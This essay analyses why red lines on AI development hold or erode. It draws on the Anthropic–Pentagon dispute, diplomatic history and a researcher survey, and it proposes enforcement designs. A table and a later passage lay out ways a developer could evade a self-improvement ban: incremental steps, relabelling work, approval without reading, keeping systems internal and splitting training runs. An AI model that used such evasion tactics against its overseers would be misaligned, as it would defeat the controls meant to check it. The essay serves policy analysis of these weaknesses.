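States failed to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons in Geneva, so there was no ban for anyone to break or enforce. The failure showed that states disagree, but not how strictly a ban would be enforced or whether states would ignore one they had signed. Guterres also lost little credibility as an enforcer, because everyone knew that he couldn't make Russia or the United States sign.

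A missed deadline can still weaken a future line by changing what people expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autonomous drone would cost an arms company $100 million to develop and bring in $150 million, or nothing if governments banned it first. If the company thinks the chance of a ban is 40 per cent, it expects to earn $90 million and doesn't build the drone. After the talks miss their deadline, it lowers its estimate to 25 per cent, expects to earn $112.5 million and goes ahead. The company and the armies that buy its drones then have a reason to oppose a ban.

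Armies are already acquiring such technology. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to the target. If talks last two more years, more armies will have weapons they don't want to give up. The delay would cause this harm even if nobody had announced a deadline.

Missing announced deadlines could do further harm if people stop taking them seriously. A diplomat who saw the 2026 deadline missed may put less effort into meeting the 2027 one. So far there is little sign that governments have lost interest in AI itself. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, whereas five delegations mentioned it four years earlier. However, the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents that summer probably explain much of the increase, and a government can mention AI in a speech without committing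 to anything.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, a company resisting a government, has so far lost the most by defending an AI red line. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insisted on two exceptions, which he called red lines. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Conversation's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute* points out that limiting use to lawful purposes gives little lasting protection, because governments can change or reinterpret laws.

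Amodei refused to give way. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government bar its contractors from using the company's products. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The day after Anthropic's refusal, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Claude in that war, even though it began removing the model from its systems earlier in the year. This use didn't necessarily cross Anthropic's lines, because the company's two exceptions still allowed many uses in war. Officers could use Claude to summarise intelligence or rank possible targets and still decide for themselves what to strike.

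#### In court

The government issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one was unlawful and had punished the company for speaking out. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

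On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said that the company's actions mattered under the law, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon reasonably feared that it might add more to block tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

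The Pentagon has a serious argument. A commander can't have software refuse an order halfway through an operation, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide how the military fights. Those are reasons to buy from another company, but they don't by themselves explain why the government should also stop its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised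 no legal question of broad importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

#### What the penalty teaches other companies

Anthropic kept its line and the government punished it for doing so, which could weaken other companies' lines too. A company will keep a limit on what its customers may do when

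$$w > k + s \times f$$

where $w$ is what keeping the limit is worth to the company, including its conscience and the loyalty of its staff, $k$ is the business it loses, $s$ is the chance that the government punishes it for refusing, and $f$ is what that punishment would cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $w$ is 100 million dollars and the lost contract is worth 60 million. If the company fears no punishment, it keeps its limit. After watching what happened to Anthropic, it sees a 25 per cent chance of a penalty costing 200 million. The right side rises to 110 million and the company gives way, although nobody has crossed any line.

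The punishment was also very public, so every supplier knows that the others have seen it. If Judge Lin was right about the officials' motive, the publicity was deliberate, and the government was enforcing its own red line against suppliers who set conditions.

The penalty also affects Anthropic's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption while the ruling stands. Contractors now have a reason to prefer AI models whose developers are unlikely to quarrel with the Pentagon.

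The ruling may also discourage companies from building limits into their products. A developer can enforce its line more reliably by training a model to refuse certain tasks than by relying on a contract clause, which somebody has to take to court. But the majority treated Anthropic's control over the model as part of the risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude while the Pentagon was running it. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

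The dispute is good for Anthropic's reputation. The company lost government business and risked losing more to keep two promises, which is stronger evidence of resolve than any policy document. Yet in the same month it dropped its promise to pause development. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because Anthropic could keep the first two promises by refusing to sign a contract, without having to measure a model's abilities or stop building new ones. If it had paused development, it might have lost its place among the leading developers.

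Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own products. Because OpenAI was willing to make a deal, the Pentagon could punish Anthropic and still have a supplier of AI. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two exceptions, the government would have found it much harder to blacklist them all.

Companies were already giving up such limits before anyone was punished for keeping one. In 2018, 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and later adopted principles that restricted its work on weapons and surveillance. In early 2025 it dropped that pledge to compete for defence contracts, according to The Conversation. So if other developers now accept "all lawful purposes", the desire for military contracts may explain it just as well as fear of being punished like Anthropic. A victory for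 Anthropic before the full appeals court would reduce that fear, but the Pentagon could still give its contracts to companies that ask for no exceptions.

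## What would make an AI red line hold?

Anthropic could keep its two exceptions partly because anyone could see whether it had signed the Pentagon's contract. Most AI red lines are harder to apply, and a developer may be able to get past one without openly defying anyone. Dan Altman, the political scientist who counted land grabs since 1918, found that states often get past each other's red lines by finding a gap in them.

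### How opponents get round a line

Altman describes a crisis as one in which a challenger takes what it can without asking, and an opponent sets red lines to stop it. Scholars usually describe a crisis as a contest of nerve, in which each side tries to show that it would fight. One of Altman's cases is the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and 1949. Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without attacking the Western troops there. The United States and Britain flew in food and coal, so the Soviet Union could stop them only by shooting down aircraft. In Altman's data, states have gained territory far more often by taking it than by threatening another state into handing it over.

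Diplomats call this kind of move a fait accompli, or accomplished fact. *Salami Tactics* (2021) gives the examples of a wider patrol route, a new fort and an occupied hill. The other side then has to accept the change or try to reverse it, which is a much harder choice if reversing it means a fight. A state using salami tactics makes a series of such moves, and each small one matters more because others may follow. In AI, publishing a model's weights is close to a perfect fait accompli, because no regulator can get them back once thousands of people have downloaded them.

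Altman lists four weaknesses that make a line vulnerable to this treatment. A line is arbitrary if no natural boundary marks it, so a step just past it looks much like a step just before it. It is imprecise if people can't tell exactly where it runs, and incomplete if it leaves open another route to the same gain. It is hard to verify if the enforcer can't tell whether anyone has crossed it. The Beijing statement's ban on AI systems improving themselves without human approval and help has all four weaknesses.

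| Weakness | The problem with a ban on autonomous self-improvement | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | AI can take over research a little at a time, with no obvious stopping place | Give AI slightly more of the work with each new model |
| Imprecise | "Improve" could mean tidying some code or designing a successor | Describe the work as routine maintenance |
| Incomplete | The ban does not apply if people approve and assist | Have an employee approve every change without reading it |
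| Hard to verify | The work happens on the company's own computers | Keep the system internal and say nothing |

Replacing a vague limit with a countable one can draw attention away from what the other party intends. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that American officials have long preferred tangible indicators. During the Cold War, they debated the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes and gave too little attention to what the Soviet Union wanted. He thinks early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb put too much weight on a red line for similar reasons. An AI regulator could likewise track the size of every training run and miss what a company plans to do with the model.

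Clear public threats can also backfire. As Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers (2022) warned in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line and that a public threat can provoke defiance. A leader who gives way after a televised ultimatum looks bullied, but in private he can give way and pretend it was his own idea. They didn't think the United States should abandon red lines altogether, however.

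Drawing on Altman's research, NSI (2018) likewise calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" against an accomplished fact. NSI recommends tripwires, with West Berlin as the precedent. The Western garrison there was too small to hold the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers and probably started a war. An inspector working inside an AI company could serve a similar purpose, because the company would have to deceive or evict the inspector before crossing a line. NSI adds that placing a tripwire can provoke the other side, and a company might well regard a resident inspector as a spy.

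### What AI researchers say

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers about red lines. They had invited 182, and held the interviews in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

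The participants were divided over whether red lines were a good answer to it, and even supporters saw difficulties. Several of these match the weaknesses Altman describes. One participant pointed out that a compiler, an ordinary tool that translates and speeds up programs, could count as a kind of self-improvement. Another, at a leading company, said verifying that developers were obeying would be "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable degree of surveillance.

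Timing was the other worry. A line drawn too early could block useful work, and one drawn too late wouldn't help when people needed it. One researcher expected AI to pass a threshold, such as automating AI research, without much happening, which would make the threshold look "pretty silly". A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule treats harmless and dangerous cases alike, but it also leaves no room to argue for an exception.

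The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each opinion is. Only about one in seven invited researchers took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The team had Claude, Anthropic's model, sort the transcripts by position, and Field alone devised the themes. People at AI companies also stand to benefit from lighter rules, though anonymity made it easier for them to be frank.

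Almost all participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Their proposals included compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more information about models used only internally. These measures would help with the hardest of Altman's weaknesses to fix. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

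But a government that receives such reports still has to decide which figure would make it step in. If it decides only after seeing the reported figure, it faces the same argument over definitions that followed the Fudan experiments.

### Fewer lines or more?

Manheim argues against drawing red lines that nobody is ready to enforce. The economist Stephen Roach makes a similar complaint about diplomacy in *Trump's Red Line Inflation Problem*. He accuses China's president, Xi Jinping, of "red line inflation" because Xi treats so many issues as non-negotiable: Taiwan, China's control of Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, Communist Party rule, and the country's right to development. Other governments can see that Xi is determined but can't tell which issues matter most to him.

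Adding red lines can also weaken the existing ones, even if none has been ignored, because enforcement capacity is limited. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to investigate 20 suspected breaches a year. With four lines and five suspected breaches of each, it can investigate them all. With 16 lines and five suspected breaches of each, it can investigate only one in four, so the chance of a response falls by three-quarters even for the original four lines.

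This argument applies more to regulators than to campaigners, because campaigners' lists don't take up inspectors' time. But some campaigners accept part of Manheim's point. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who has defended the Global Call for AI Red Lines in online debate, agrees that some red lines are useless and that some might do more harm than good.

A shorter list has its own drawbacks. Developers may assume that anything left off it is permitted. A government that keeps only the lines it can enforce may also drop the ones that matter most. The line against deception would probably be among the first dropped, because deception is so hard to catch.

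Von Wendt would keep red lines but write them as rules for developers' decisions, such as how much computing power they may use in training. These decisions leave traces in chip orders, electricity bills and computer logs. Governments have already used computing power to select models for closer scrutiny. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cite as examples the EU's AI Act and an American executive order that the Trump administration withdrew in January 2025. They add that there is no standard method of measuring computing power, and that even a model's capability is an imperfect proxy for risk.

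Better training methods can also loosen a limit on computing power without anyone amending it. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. After three years, a developer who stays just under the limit can build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power.

### Build the brakes first

A government can't carry out a threat to halt AI development if it doesn't know where the chips are. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) therefore want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand. This would include controls on specialised chips and plans for emergencies. They favour an eventual worldwide halt, which might last decades, but argue that people who disagree about a halt should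 still want the ability to order one.

Building the means of enforcement before drawing a red line addresses the part of the erosion argument about empty threats. A line drawn after inspectors have mapped the data centres would be easier to believe than one drawn before. It also gives the target less to defy while enforcement is being built, since nobody has yet told it to stop doing anything.

The main drawback of Barnett and Scher's plan is that, as they acknowledge, it would delay the benefits of AI. They also call it difficult to implement and incomplete as a strategy. A government with the power to switch off any large data centre could also use it against a company it disliked. But if nobody sets a limit beforehand, officials will have to choose one during an emergency, while companies with billions of dollars at stake are lobbying them.

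### Yellow lines and safety margins

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory propose a "yellow line" as a warning before each red line. They think safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Their red lines lie where capability is far ahead of safety. Models would need only basic tests until they crossed the yellow line, and then much stricter proof that they are safe.

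Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, because nobody can estimate these risks precisely. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, set cautiously.

How wide the margin should be depends on how fast models are improving. If a model becomes dangerous at a test score of $D$, the yellow line should be no higher than

$$D - r\,(t_1 + t_2) - e$$

where $r$ is how many points models gain each month, $t_1$ is the number of months between tests, $t_2$ is the number of months it takes to put safeguards in place, and $e$ is the most by which a test might understate a model's ability. Suppose the danger point is 80, models gain three points a month, testers return every two months, safeguards take three months, and the test might be five points too low. The yellow line then belongs at 60. If models start to gain six points a month, it has to move down to 45.

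A ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent AI progress from accelerating, so a margin between the yellow and red lines based on last year's pace may be too small when people need it most. With a wider margin, more models will cross the yellow line without causing any harm, and newspaper readers may come to see yellow lines as false alarms. Inspectors and engineers might not, if each crossing leads to a familiar routine, such as an extra month of testing.

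### Deciding on the response beforehand

Salami tactics work when the only available response is too drastic for any single step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company advances in ten steps, each of which earns it $12 million and does $10 million of harm. The regulator can order a halt, but the court battle and lost jobs would cost $50 million. Stopping any single step isn't worth that much, so the company takes all ten and does $100 million of harm.

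Now suppose the law also lets the regulator impose a $15 million fine for each step, at an administrative cost of $2 million. The regulator has a reason to punish every step, and the company loses $3 million each time it takes one.

The probation trials in Hawaii and elsewhere suggest that small, certain penalties can improve the conduct that officials monitor, though not necessarily anything else. Fixing penalties in advance also reduces the pressure Karnofsky described inside Anthropic, where finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant an enormous cost. But a rich company may treat a small fine as a price. An automatic penalty also applies when the test was wrong, and politicians can still avoid imposing it, as the EU did when it set its first deficit penalties at zero after making them harder to block in 2011.

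A quick response also gives the enforcer more bargaining power, because just after a crossing the violator doesn't know what will happen. The enforcer can offer to hold back in return for a concession. Within weeks of threatening air strikes in response to the Ghouta attack, the United States got Syria to agree to give up its chemical weapons. A regulator could similarly offer a lighter penalty to a company that has just admitted a breach if the company opens its records. A year later, the company may have concluded that nobody was going to act, and it would have much less reason to accept.

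#### Rivals who don't comply

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote clauses that let them loosen their safeguards if a competitor was less careful. Such a clause can make a promise easier to believe, because the company won't have to ruin itself to keep it. But it also ties the promise to the least careful company. If a developer has five rivals and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all five do is

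$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so there is a 41 per cent chance that something will trigger the clause. If every company has a similar clause, one breach could release them all. The company that benefits from the exception also decides whether it applies. A safer clause would have an outside body confirm the rival's breach, and would let the company lower its safeguards only as far as the rival's and only for a few months.

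#### Deliberate vagueness

A government can be precise about the limit and vague about the punishment. Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member decides for itself what action to take. Threats of economic sanctions made between 1971 and 2000 offer some support for being clear about demands. Governments specified what they wanted in 74 per cent of these threats and specified the punishment in 47 per cent. The threats with specific demands succeeded more often than those without.

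Vague punishments suit relations between states better than domestic law, where companies can expect to know the penalties they face. A vague limit is more dangerous than a vague punishment. It might make a nervous developer stay well within the limit, but a bold one will treat unclear cases as allowed. When a company interprets its own vague limit, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, the vagueness benefits hardly anyone else.

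### Threatening to sabotage a rival

All these remedies assume that somebody has authority over the developer, but nobody has authority over the United States or China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes that the two countries deter each other. Each would limit dangerous AI development at home and threaten to sabotage any of the other's projects that went too far. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed.

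MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts their description of the rivalry but doubts the threat would work. It calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible, partly because sabotage may not stop a rival's progress. Suppose a government values a finished system at $200 billion. Destroying a $10 billion data centre would not deter it if it could rebuild within a year. The saboteur would have to keep sabotaging the project, and might start a war by doing so.

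Gradual progress makes it hard to say when to strike an AI project. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected self-improvement to arrive by degrees, rather than be switched on one day. A nuclear test is a single event that instruments can detect across the world. There may be no comparable moment when an AI project becomes intolerable, and a government that waits for one could wait too long.

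A line can still work when change is gradual. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is an arbitrary point on a smooth scale, but police can enforce it because they have a breath test and a routine penalty. Sabotage is a more drastic penalty, and a government would find it hard to justify using it against a foreign data centre because a model had scored 81 instead of 79. An arbitrary limit therefore works better with graded penalties than with a threat of sabotage.

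Secrecy could also destabilise a balance based on sabotage, which Barnett and Scher think would be stable only if each country could see and damage the other's projects. Both conditions probably hold at present, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips. But AI companies would need security that kept out terrorists while still letting in a rival government. If developers learned to train powerful models on fewer chips, or protected their data centres better, each side would have to guess what the other was doing. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such a balance as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, though they are comparing it with a halt that they already favour.

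### Rewriting one line

The ban on self-improvement would be easier to enforce if it specified which act is banned, how to detect it and who must respond. Here is one possible version, with invented figures.

| Part | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| Limit | No developer may start a training run of more than $10^{25}$ calculations that an AI system has designed, unless two named employees have reviewed and signed the plan |
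| Measurement | Data centres log every run above that size, and inspectors compare the logs with the signed plans |
| Judge | A public inspectorate with the right to enter data centres, paid for by a levy on all developers |
| Deadline | The developer reports each run within three days, and the inspectorate rules on any suspected breach within two weeks |
| Automatic response | The first unsigned run brings a 30-day ban on large training runs, the second a six-month ban, and the third the loss of the developer's licence |

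This removes much of the argument about what "self-improvement" means. The test is whether a run has two signatures, and a company can't settle that by surveying its own staff. The inspectorate also has a penalty it could plausibly impose the first time a company breaks the rule.

The number is still arbitrary. A developer could split the work into 12 runs of $9 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, each below the limit, and use more than ten times the permitted amount in total. The rule could count all runs that contribute to the same model, but lawyers would then argue about which runs those were.

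"Reviewed" is also imprecise, because an employee could sign a 500-page plan after reading the first page, especially if the AI system wrote it and the company was in a hurry. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people slow the research down, companies will try to remove them "by all means". The inspectorate could require reviewers to answer questions about the plan, but it would need inspectors who understood the plan.

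The rule is also incomplete. A model might become much more capable without a large training run, through better software tools or by designing faster chips. A developer could also move its work to a country that hadn't adopted the rule.

Verification would be better than it is now, but how much better depends on the kind of breach. Suppose inspectors check a random fifth of all runs. A company that starts ten unsigned runs has a chance of

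$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

of being caught at least once, so random checks work well against a company that advances in small steps. A company that needs only one run to get what it wants has an 80 per cent chance of escaping. Checking every large run would close that gap, provided that the developer had no data centre the inspectors didn't know about.
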